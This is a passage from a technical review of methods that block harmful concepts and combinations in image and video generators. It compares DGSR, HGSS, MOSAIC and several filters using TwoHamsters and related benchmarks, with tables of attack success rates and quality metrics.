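Once the gate opens, DGSR weakens words in two ways. First, it multiplies the vectors of every token in span $i$ by $1-c_i$, where $c_i$ is the span's highest suppression score with any other span. If the highest score for "knife" is 0.8, with "stab", the vectors for "knife" shrink to a fifth of their size. DGSR therefore also weakens the word across the whole picture, but only in pictures where it has detected a dangerous relation.

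DGSR also subtracts a penalty from each span's logit, and this penalty varies from place to place:

$$S_{p,i}=\sum_j A_{p,j}R_{ij},\qquad \tilde A_{p,i}=\mathrm{softmax}_i(Z_{p,i}-S_{p,i})$$

A span's penalty is large where spans with which it has a dangerous relation are strong. Gong and colleagues show that the new weights of two spans satisfy

$$\frac{\tilde A_{p,i}}{\tilde A_{p,j}}=\frac{A_{p,i}}{A_{p,j}}\,e^{-(S_{p,i}-S_{p,j})}$$

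In the earlier example, "bear" and "bird" had weights of 0.88 and 0.12 at one position. A penalty of 1.5 on "bear" and 0 on "bird" lowers the ratio of their weights from 7.33 to $7.33\times e^{-1.5}\approx1.64$, so the weights become about 0.62 and 0.38. Equal penalties would change nothing, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

DGSR's own penalties can't be as large as 1.5. No score exceeds 1 and a span has no relation with itself, so a span's penalty is at most the combined weight of the others, $1-A_{p,i}$. The stronger word's penalty here is at most 0.12, which would lower its weight from 0.88 to about 0.87. The weaker word's penalty is at most 0.88, which would lower its weight from 0.12 to about 0.05.

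The penalty therefore works mainly where another word dominates. With "knife" and "woman", it would reduce the influence of "knife" on the woman's body and hardly change the knife's region. This seems a sensible way to break a relation while keeping both objects, although Gong and colleagues do not discuss it.

The change may also be stronger than it appears from these weights. They cover only the text spans, but under joint attention each position also attends to thousands of image tokens. DGSR multiplies the change in the weights by the spans' values and adds the result to the attention output, without scaling it down for the share of attention that goes to image tokens.

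Gong and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones matter. The ASRs below are averages over four sets of prompts about violence.

| Version of DGSR | Average ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 45.3% | 22.4 | 30.5 |
| Relation penalty only | 51.4% | 21.8 | 30.7 |
| Whole-span suppression only | 53.5% | 23.8 | 30.1 |
| No updates between neighbours in the graph | 53.7% | 22.7 | 30.4 |
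| Static relation policy | 60.2% | 22.2 | 30.3 |
| Graph built from text alone | 62.2% | 23.1 | 30.2 |

The relation penalty alone was safer on average than whole-span suppression alone and gave better pictures. This is good evidence for acting on relations, though whole-span suppression had a lower ASR on I2P (39.5% compared with 43.7%). The large increase for the text-only graph also supports Gong and colleagues' criticism of CoGFD, which uses such a graph.

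### Training on matched prompts

The added network first learns to tell unsafe graphs from benign ones. It then trains on pairs of prompts that differ in one interaction. In one example, a man and a woman stand in a kitchen beside a loaf of bread. In the unsafe prompt the man uses a knife to stab the woman, and in the safe prompt he uses it to slice the bread. Training compares the relations knife–stab and stab–woman with knife–slice and slice–bread.

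Let $s_u$ and $s_s$ be the average suppression scores for the unsafe and safe relations. Part of the loss is

$$\max(0,\;0.3-s_u+s_s)$$

This term is zero once the unsafe relations score at least 0.3 higher than the safe ones. Two other terms push $s_u$ towards 1 and $s_s$ towards 0. Relations that both prompts share, such as man–knife, stay in the graph as context but are not included in this loss.

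In the last stage, the network learns to make FLUX.1 respond to the unsafe prompt as the original model would respond to the safe one. With $F$ as the original model's velocity prediction, the aim is

$$F^{\text{DGSR}}(x_t,\text{stab the woman})\approx F(x_t,\text{slice the bread})$$

A separate loss keeps the predictions for benign prompts unchanged. Unlike CoGFD's loss, this training specifies what should replace the harmful picture.

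A child drinking wine would be harder to handle. The natural safe counterpart is a child drinking juice, which would mark child–drink and drink–wine as the relations to suppress. But a child drinking juice also contains child–drink, and an adult drinking wine contains drink–wine, so the score for drink–wine would have to depend on who is drinking. The updates between neighbours make this possible, and leaving them out raised the ASR for violence. The training data would also need to include adults drinking wine as benign examples. Gong and colleagues did not test such a case, and their example of violence contains the word "stab", which is a much more obvious clue.

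### Results on unsafe prompts

On FLUX.1, Gong and colleagues compared DGSR with eight other methods for nudity, violence and blood, using I2P and three sets of adversarial prompts, including Ring-A-Bell. Of the methods in the table below, EraseAnything trains a small adapter for FLUX.1, and SafeRoPE rotates the vectors in attention heads that it associates with risk. Neighbour FID measures how well a method preserves harmless concepts close to violence. SSIM measures how closely the structure of benign pictures matches that of the original model's pictures, and 1 means identical.

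| Method | Nudity ASR, I2P | Violence ASR, I2P | Violence ASR, Ring-A-Bell | Blood ASR, I2P | Neighbour FID, violence | General FID | CLIP score | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 15.7% | 65.5% | 75.7% | 57.3% | – | – | 30.9 | 1.000 |
| ESD | 9.2% | 54.9% | 66.8% | 34.6% | 35.2 | 23.1 | 28.4 | 0.493 |
| EraseAnything | 7.5% | 33.2% | 51.5% | 37.9% | 30.9 | 21.8 | 30.2 | 0.584 |
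| SafeRoPE | 7.7% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 39.5% | 26.1 | 21.9 | 30.8 | 0.672 |
| CoGFD | 8.1% | 42.6% | 55.2% | 37.2% | 28.4 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 0.664 |
| GrOCE | 8.1% | 40.2% | 52.4% | 34.4% | 27.5 | 22.3 | 30.1 | 0.715 |
| DGSR | 3.2% | 34.8% | 41.3% | 23.5% | 23.8 | 21.5 | 30.8 | 0.752 |

DGSR had the lowest ASR in 10 of 12 tests. EraseAnything did slightly better on violence in I2P, and ESD did better on nudity in Ring-A-Bell, with an ASR of 11.0% compared with 19.8% for DGSR. DGSR also preserved harmless pictures best. EraseAnything's small lead on violence came with a neighbour FID of 30.9, compared with 23.8 for DGSR.

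DGSR is far from safe. More than a third of the I2P prompts for violence still succeeded, as did 58.0% of those from UnlearnDiffAtk, which adapts its adversarial prompts to each method. The tests count any violent or bloody picture as a failure. They show that DGSR reduces unsafe content, but a method that suppressed "knife" everywhere could also score well on them.

The improvements were larger for video. Gong and colleagues tested two video models with two sets of prompts each and measured the share of frames that contained nudity or gore. On Wan2.2, the nudity rate for the general prompts fell from 59.46% to 20.92%, and the gore rate fell from 66.42% to 26.00%. The best earlier method reduced nudity only to 43.21% and gore to 50.50%. On Open-Sora, nudity fell from 58.29% to 10.79%. A score for how consistent the main subject looks from frame to frame dropped by less than one point on both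 models.

### The matched-prompt test

Gong and colleagues separately tested on FLUX.1 whether DGSR removes an interaction while keeping the objects. They wrote 180 new pairs of harmful and benign prompts, 60 each for nudity, violence and blood. The prompts in each pair had the same subjects, objects and setting, and differed only in the key action or its target. They generated pictures with three random seeds and used a vision-language model to check for the harmful interaction, the benign interaction and the shared objects.

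Selective erasure success (SES) uses only the cases where the original model drew the harmful interaction and all the shared objects:

$$\text{SES}=\frac{\text{cases with the interaction gone and every shared object kept}}{\text{cases where the original drew the interaction and every shared object}}$$

An edit that prevents a stabbing by deleting the knife counts as a failure. The restriction also prevents a method from getting credit for pictures the original model would have failed to draw. Such failures made Stable Diffusion 1.4 look safer than it was in the TwoHamsters audit.

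DGSR had an SES of 70.4%, higher than EraseAnything, SafeRoPE and CoGFD. Gong and colleagues also report that DGSR drew the benign interactions nearly as accurately as the original model. This is the best evidence so far that a method can block a relation and keep its components. In the other 29.6% of cases, the harmful interaction still appeared, a shared object was missing, or both happened. SES doesn't distinguish these failures, although the first is a safety problem and the second makes the model less useful.

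The test prompts were not in the training data, but they came from the same three categories and used the same kind of pairing. The result therefore applies to the kinds of relation labelled in the network's training data. All the judgements came from one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so human ratings would be a useful check.

### Keeping modifiers with the right nouns

When DGSR weakens a whole span, it may leave that object's modifiers behind. Saha and colleagues found this after other kinds of erasure, when the wood of a missing bench appeared on a bird. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests a method, Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery (HGSS), on Stable Diffusion 1.4. HGSS is meant to prevent leftover modifiers by editing the text vectors that cross-attention uses.

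HGSS extends an earlier method, Semantic Surgery, which subtracts a direction for the unwanted concept from the prompt's vectors. To find the words to erase, HGSS searches for the target's name and then checks WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a poodle is a kind of mammal. If neither step finds a match, it compares CLIP vectors. A rule for compound nouns ensures that erasing mammals doesn't also remove a baseball bat.

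HGSS treats the remaining phrases as the ones to keep and extracts pairs of a modifier and its head noun from them. If the target is "car" and the prompt is "a yellow car and a green tree", the pair to protect is "green" and "tree". HGSS applies a loss based on SynGen's to these pairs only, pulling the attention maps for "green" and "tree" together and pushing them away from those for the rest of the prompt. Pairs whose words are close together get the most weight. SynGen changes the latent image, but HGSS changes the text vectors, making three updates early in a 50-step run.

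HGSS also encodes a version of the prompt in which padding replaces the erased words. It moves the vectors at the erased positions towards those of the padded version and keeps the vectors for the remaining words close to their original values, so that subtracting "car" disturbs "tree" less.

Dai and colleagues tested the parts separately on SEE, a benchmark by Saha and colleagues. In the table, "evasion" means that narrower concepts survive after a broader one is erased, and "leakage" means attribute leakage.

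| Version | Erased concept (lower is better) | Related concepts kept | Evasion | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.70% | 92.17% | 91.65% | 35.01% |
| Semantic Surgery | 25.30% | 31.22% | 29.54% | 82.22% |
| With better word finding | 9.88% | 21.39% | 12.19% | 42.44% |
| With binding | 24.71% | 31.31% | 29.40% | 72.01% |
| HGSS, with both | 8.08% | 30.04% | 10.02% | 38.30% |

HGSS removed almost all of the extra leakage, mostly by finding the right words to erase. Better word finding alone cut leakage by 40 points, while binding alone cut it by 10. Binding was more useful for related concepts, where it recovered most of what better word finding had lost.

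HGSS's weak point is retention: it kept only 30.04% of related concepts, while UCE kept 66.85%. Dai and colleagues caution that the two figures use different sets of concepts to preserve, so the true gap may be smaller. Poor retention could also make leakage look better than it is, because if the bird is missing from a picture, the picture can't show a wooden bird. Retention is easier to compare on UnlearnCanvas, where recognition of other objects after one was erased was 94.63% with HGSS and 98.27% with Semantic Surgery.

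HGSS erases one target at a time, so with "wine" as the target it would remove wine from pictures of adults too. Because HGSS edits each prompt separately, a developer could decouple wine from children by running it only when the prompt names a child, using WordNet to help recognise words such as "toddler". Dai and colleagues did not try this, and the poor result for DGSR's text-only graph suggests that checking only the prompt could miss many harmful pictures.

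### Removing several things from one scene

*MOSAIC* (Ko, Kim and Lee, 2026) is a method for removing several unwanted concepts from one picture, such as Mario and a polar bear standing side by side. Making a harmful combination safe is a different task, because it requires removing only one of the concepts or the relation between them. If MOSAIC removed both the child and the wine, it would solve the safety problem but leave the user with neither.

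Mosaic starts with a small adapter for each concept, trained to erase that concept from FLUX.1. At each early denoising step, it runs the original model and each adapted version, then measures where their predicted velocities differ. The differences mostly cluster around the object to be erased, so Mosaic uses them to make a mask for each concept. It uses the adapted model's prediction inside the mask and the original model's prediction elsewhere. Ko and colleagues call the method training-free, but this is true only of the blending, since each adapter has to be trained.

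Mosaic removed both targets in 55.2% of scenes with two cartoon characters and in 34.2% of scenes with a character and an object. An adapted version of MACE did so in 29.2% and 20.9%, and averaging EraseAnything's adapters into one did so in only 4.0% and 2.9%.

Some of the failures come from the adapters. Used alone, they removed characters 91% of the time on average but objects 58% of the time, and the one for "wolf" succeeded in 16.3% of pictures. If the removals in a pair succeeded independently, Mosaic would have removed both characters about 82% of the time and a character with an object about 53% of the time. Its actual rates were about two thirds of these, so removing things from a shared scene seems harder than removing each one separately.

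The masks could still help with decoupling, because a developer could apply the adapter for "wine" only to the region of the glass and not to the child. This requires the concept to occupy a specific part of the picture. Ko and colleagues found that the approach doesn't extend naturally to artistic styles, which cover the whole image, and that the masks sometimes matched poorly even for objects.

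### Added work, and who controls it

These checks slow down generation. DGSR needed 5.07 seconds per picture, compared with 3.60 for CoGFD and 3.50 for ESD, whose edited weights add no work during generation. HGSS took about 1.3 times as long as Semantic Surgery. Mosaic needed 2.55 times the computation of ordinary generation, and limiting it to fewer steps reduced both the computation and its success. Introspective Attention Modulation runs the network twice at each step, so it probably takes about twice as long.

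DGSR also needs labels that are hard to collect. Someone has to decide which relations are harmful, write a safe counterpart for each unsafe prompt and identify the words involved. This is manageable for stabbing, but for the contested pairs in TwoHamsters, people would first have to agree on whether the relation is harmful. HGSS and GrOCE avoid this work by erasing named concepts, but that means they can't distinguish a cook from an attacker.

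More basically, these methods protect a picture only if the person running the model wants them to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that people who have a model's weights can remove the parts of the code that prevent harmful uses. DGSR is one of those parts, and the original FLUX.1 works normally without it. By contrast, removing a safety edit from the weights takes some fine-tuning, unless the unedited version is already public, as it is for FLUX.1.

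When a company runs the model on its own servers, users receive only the pictures and can't switch the module off. Azam and colleagues designed their method partly for services where a user might add an adapter that undoes the model's safety training. The method still works in that case, as long as the company controls the generation code.

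## Whether the separation holds for new combinations

A developer who wants to block pictures of children with wine has to start from examples, and users will ask for things the examples don't cover. Their requests can differ from the examples in three ways. They can use new wording for a known pair, such as "a small boy sipping Merlot", a new pair with the same theme, such as a teenager with a cocktail, or a new theme that involves a different kind of harm, such as a pig in a mosque.

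| Test | Examples used in training | Requests used in the test | Hardest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoHamsters, erasure methods | One pair | Many prompts for the same pair | New wording |
| HarmfulCmb | One prompt, which CoGFD expands into a graph | 99 other prompts with the same theme | New pair |
| DGSR's matched prompts | Labelled interactions in three categories | New interactions in the same categories | New pair |
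| TwoHamsters, detectors | Half of the pairs | The other half | New pair, perhaps sometimes a new theme |

HarmfulCmb's test prompts include both new wordings of trained concept pairs and new pairs. After training on "child drinking wine", the prompt "young person drinking from a wine glass" is only new wording, while "underage teen with a cocktail" is a new pair. Nie and colleagues trained a separate model for each theme and tested it only on that theme, so their results do not show whether blocking images of underage drinking affects images of underage smoking.

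Gong and colleagues tested DGSR on 180 matched pairs of prompts whose interaction templates they had kept out of its training data. Its 70.4% success rate is therefore a result for new pairs, though within the same three categories of harm. None of these tests was designed to exclude a whole theme from training.

### How the metric changes the verdict

TwoHamsters has two safety metrics, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same method. MDR is the defence rate over all prompts, and CMDR is the defence rate among pictures that contain both components.

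Suppose that, before any intervention, 100 prompts for a harmful pair produce 99 pictures containing both components, 98 of them unsafe. One intervention then keeps the components from appearing together, while another leaves both in the picture but changes how they relate.

| | Pictures with both | Unsafe pictures | MDR | CMDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99 | 98 | 2% | 1% |
| Components kept apart | 20 | 19 | 81% | 5% |
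| Relation changed | 99 | 20 | 80% | 80% |

The two interventions prevent almost the same number of unsafe pictures, but the one that keeps the components apart looks like a failure by CMDR, because CMDR covers only the 20 pictures in which that intervention did not work. There is no reason to expect those pictures to be safer than before. MDR also counts the 80 pictures that lack a component, the result decoupling is meant to produce.

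MDR alone is not enough, because a model that drew only grey squares would score 100%. A tester also needs to measure single-concept retention (SCR), to check that the model can still draw single concepts such as wine. The safe alignment rate (SAR), which covers safe combinations, can identify a model that draws single objects well but draws pairs poorly, as AdvUnlearn's model did.

The safe combinations should include some that share a component with the blocked pair, such as an adult with wine and a child with juice. Otherwise, a model that never drew wine beside anyone could pass both checks. Gong and colleagues' benign interaction accuracy is one such check, measuring how often the model draws the harmless version of a scene with the same people and objects.

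CMDR suits methods like DGSR, which are meant to keep both components and change the relation between them. Its weakness is that the edited model determines which pictures are counted. If an edit removes a component from most of the unsafe pictures, CMDR can rise even though no relation has changed, as it did from 1% to 5% in the example.

Selective erasure success (SES), which Gong and colleagues used to test DGSR, avoids this because the original model's pictures determine which cases count. In the example, keeping the components apart would score at most 1 in 98 on SES, or about 1%, and changing the relation would score about 80%. SES counts leaving out a component as a failure, so it is a fair test of DGSR but a harsh one for CoGFD.

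Nie and colleagues used another measure, the Erase-Retain Score. It divides the change in the combination's CLIP score by the change in its components' scores, so a higher value is better. CoGFD averaged 8.19. The ratio is useful only alongside the size of the two changes, because a method that lowered the combination's score by 0.5 and the components' by 0.05 would get 10 despite erasing almost nothing.

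### Nine methods on SDXL

Zhang and colleagues applied nine suppression methods to SDXL. Two only add text, either a system prompt or a negative prompt. RECE and SPEED calculate new weights directly, as UCE does, and PromptSlider learns a text vector that turns a concept up or down. Some of the benchmark's authors also developed KSCU, which fine-tunes the model at selected denoising steps.

The paper's setup mentions both four and ten concept pairs. The results below cover ten, according to the results section and the table's caption. The number four probably comes from an April 2026 version, which covered only four pairs. In both versions, Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs with the most prompts, to limit the amount of computation.

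In the table, UAR measures how often the model drew both components of the pair it was meant to block, and NCR measures the same for the other harmful pairs.

| Method | MDR | UAR | CMDR | SCR | SAR | NCR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, unedited | 22.75% | 81.28% | 6.22% | 95.93% | 89.80% | 88.52% | – |
| System prompt | 26.60% | 78.61% | 8.53% | 96.49% | 91.60% | 78.22% | 17.92 |
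| Negative prompt | 34.12% | 71.44% | 9.82% | 94.47% | 83.60% | 71.75% | 17.03 |
| ESD | 39.87% | 66.85% | 14.89% | 93.31% | 88.60% | 71.85% | 15.53 |
| UCE | 38.60% | 65.67% | 10.76% | 93.07% | 89.06% | 70.17% | 37.26 |
| RECE | 32.36% | 71.53% | 6.92% | 86.48% | 80.58% | 66.97% | 42.50 |
| SPEED | 37.57% | 69.51% | 12.28% | 93.16% | 89.14% | 73.78% | 11.55 |
| PromptSlider | 24.38% | 79.70% | 6.47% | 95.85% | 89.20% | 74.08% | 11.61 |
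| KSCU | 44.62% | 61.00% | 13.13% | 91.32% | 88.24% | 71.41% | 12.60 |
| CoGFD | 37.57% | 69.64% | 11.78% | 95.44% | 89.62% | 74.48% | 11.52 |

None of the methods works well. With KSCU, which has the highest MDR, 55% of the harmful prompts still succeeded, compared with 77% on the unedited model. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to SDXL, since most of these methods were designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

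KSCU has the best MDR, ESD has the best CMDR, and CoGFD has the lowest FID. Most of the gain in MDR, even for ESD, comes from components missing from the images, so these methods are better described as keeping components apart than as making their relation safe.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that erasure involves a severe trade-off between safety and utility. Their main example is KSCU, which they say loses the most SCR and NCR, but in their table RECE loses more of both. CoGFD also fits the conclusion poorly, since it reduced the share of harmful prompts that produced both components by nearly 12 percentage points, while SCR fell by 0.5 and SAR by 0.2.

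A rough calculation can show whether a method has separated two concepts or only damaged them. If each component appeared as reliably in a pair as it does alone, the share of pictures with both would be at least 2 × SCR − 100%. For CoGFD this minimum is 90.9%, but the actual share was 69.6%, a gap of 21 points. The unedited model's gap is 11 points, so CoGFD made the components less likely to appear together without making either much harder to draw alone. For RECE the gap is only 1 point, so damage to the individual concepts could explain almost all of its effect. By this measure CoGFD does decouple concepts, but too weakly to be an effective safeguard.

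The large falls in NCR seem to contradict this, but the baseline of 88.52% is suspicious. In the main audit, SDXL drew both components for 76.78% of all harmful prompts. NCR covers most of the same prompts, so the unedited model should score about 77%. PromptSlider also apparently lost 14 points of NCR, even though it barely changed SCR, SAR or MDR. If the true baseline is about 77%, CoGFD lost roughly 2 points instead of 14.

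The April version reports each of its four pairs separately. The unedited models' scores differ between the two versions, so comparisons are safe only within each table. These are the MDRs for five of the rows:

| Method | Banana, milk | Bathing, camera | Mosque, pig | Black man, watermelon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, unedited | 11.00% | 32.43% | 6.90% | 0.41% |
| ESD | 32.65% | 40.54% | 21.55% | 8.20% |
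| UCE | 66.32% | 31.53% | 3.45% | 1.64% |
| KSCU | 35.74% | 48.65% | 35.34% | 24.18% |
| CoGFD | 14.43% | 36.94% | 16.38% | 74.18% |

CoGFD blocked 74% of the prompts for a Black man with a watermelon, and SCR fell only from 99.18% to 95.70%. The same method hardly affected the banana and milk, while UCE did the reverse. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that separates one pair will separate another, even after training on the second pair. The pair in CoGFD's best result refers to a racist stereotype, but a model that can't draw a Black man eating watermelon at a picnic is discriminatory too.

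These experiments test only whether the separation holds for new wording, because each edited model was tested on other prompts for the pair it had learned to suppress. NCR uses other harmful pairs, but a model scores higher when it draws them together. If a model that learned to separate bananas from milk also separated cucumbers from lubricant, another pair on the list, its NCR would fall. Zhang and colleagues could test whether the separation holds for new pairs by calculating MDR on the pictures used for NCR.

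### What filters miss

A filter blocks a prompt or a finished picture without changing the image model. Zhang and colleagues tested seven existing filters, plus a combination of two, on harmful combinations and far fewer harmless pictures. Their table gives recall, the share of harmful cases a filter catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. The false-alarm rates below follow from those figures.

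| Filter | Checks | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion safety filter | Picture | 0.00% | 0% |
| NSFW-I | Picture | 0.60% | 0% |
| MultiHeaded | Picture | 21.46% | 1% |
| PerspectiveVision | Picture | 24.74% | 1% |
| LLaVA-Guard | Picture | 46.86% | 1% |
| Q16 | Picture | 52.93% | 1% |
| NSFW-T | Prompt | 83.07% | 35% |
| NSFW-T with Q16 | Both | 92.10% | 35% |

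The filter supplied with Stable Diffusion caught nothing, as expected of a filter that looks for explicit content. LLaVA-Guard did much better, but its results varied with the kind of harm. In the April version, it caught 76% of the self-harm pictures but under 10% of the sexual ones. A viewer has to recognise an innuendo to see a banana with milk as sexual, whereas a razor against an arm is alarming on sight.

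About 92% of the test cases were harmful, so a filter that blocked everything would have had a precision and an accuracy of 92%. The combined filter had a precision of 96.82% but classified only 90% of cases correctly. Its lead, and the smaller lead of NSFW-T, are therefore less impressive than they seem. A service that blocked 35% of harmless requests would be close to unusable. NSFW-T also cannot help once a picture is circulating without its prompt.

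Some of the misses may not be mistakes. A filter fails this test if it allows a picture of a child in an arcade, although many policies would permit that picture. The recall figures therefore partly measure how closely a filter agrees with Zhang and colleagues' list.

### Detectors and unfamiliar pairs

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the image filters on their benchmark, splitting the data in two ways. In one, they split the samples at random, so every pair in the test set also appeared in training. In the other, they trained the filters on half of the pairs and tested them on the rest.

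| Recall | Before fine-tuning | Familiar pairs | Unfamiliar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded | 21.46% | 90.56% | 68.26% |
| PerspectiveVision | 24.74% | 84.87% | 69.89% |

Recall on unfamiliar pairs fell by 22 points for MultiHeaded and 15 for PerspectiveVision, but it was still far higher than before fine-tuning. The detectors evidently learned something that carries over to new pairs, though it may not be much, because many pairs on the list are similar. A detector trained on a banana with milk might easily recognise a banana with ice cream, and several pairs combine a Black person with different objects. When the data is split by pair, similar pairs can end up in both the training and test data. A stricter test would hold out a whole category, such as every pair about self-harm.

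The higher recall may also have come with many false alarms. MultiHeaded's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 77.49% on familiar pairs and 57.65% on unfamiliar ones. Together with the recall figures, this implies a precision of about 68% and 50%, so about half of its alarms on unfamiliar pairs would have been wrong. Precision this low is impossible on the mix of cases used for the original filters, where blocking everything would give a precision of 92%. Zhang and colleagues must have used a different mix or calculated F1 differently, so the F1 scores before and after fine-tuning are not comparable.

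### Whether the model encodes the harm

A method could cover new pairs much more easily if the image model represented their harmful meaning in a common form. An engineer could then find that representation and suppress it, much as ESD suppresses nudity, without listing every pair. Zhang and colleagues looked for a common representation in FLUX.1 and did not find one.

Besides the maps for each component, the April version examined attention maps for words that name the harm. It argues that if the model understood the combination, these words should draw attention to the regions of both components together, but they did not. In CLIP's feature space, pictures of the combinations were also closer to the prompts that described them than to descriptions of harmful categories.

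This evidence is suggestive but far from conclusive. A picture of a banana and milk should resemble the words "banana" and "milk" more than an abstract category of harm, whatever else the model represents. The CLIP tests also examined finished pictures, not FLUX.1's internal features. CLIP's features contain enough information to identify the known pairs, since the benchmark's evaluator relies on them and, in the April version, caught 99.49% of the harmful pictures in its test set. The evaluator could do this by recognising which two things are present, without representing harm in general. A better experiment would be to train a simple classifier on FLUX.1's internal features for some themes and test it on others.

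If Zhang and colleagues are right, a method that searches the model for an "unsafe" direction will find the component concepts instead, and suppressing them damages harmless pictures. The judgement that a child and a glass of wine don't belong together has to come from outside the model. CoGFD gets it from GPT-4 and DGSR from labelled examples, so neither needs FLUX.1 or Stable Diffusion to represent the harm. CoGFD is limited by what GPT-4 covers, and DGSR by what its examples cover.

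A list of pairs can't cover every harmful combination. A hundred concepts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Zhang and colleagues give examples where harm arises only from more than two components together, such as a plugged-in toaster, a bathtub and a barefoot person. New associations also appear as culture changes. Zhang and colleagues therefore doubt that any fixed filter could work for every combination over the long term.

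A separate model that reasons about the whole picture is a more promising way to judge it. Lv and colleagues provide some evidence from a related problem, in which individually harmless images become harmful as a set. Four commercial moderation services caught 10% to 30% of the harmful sets, far fewer than GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. Lv and colleagues then fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to name the important objects and explain how they relate before giving a verdict. Its recall rose from 45% to 92%, and it cleared 90% of the harmless sets.

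The main test used the same seven risk categories as the training data, so it does not show that the fine-tuned model can handle a new theme. A general model has an advantage here because a developer can give it a written policy. To forbid children in arcades, for example, the developer can add a sentence to the policy instead of collecting examples and retraining the image model.
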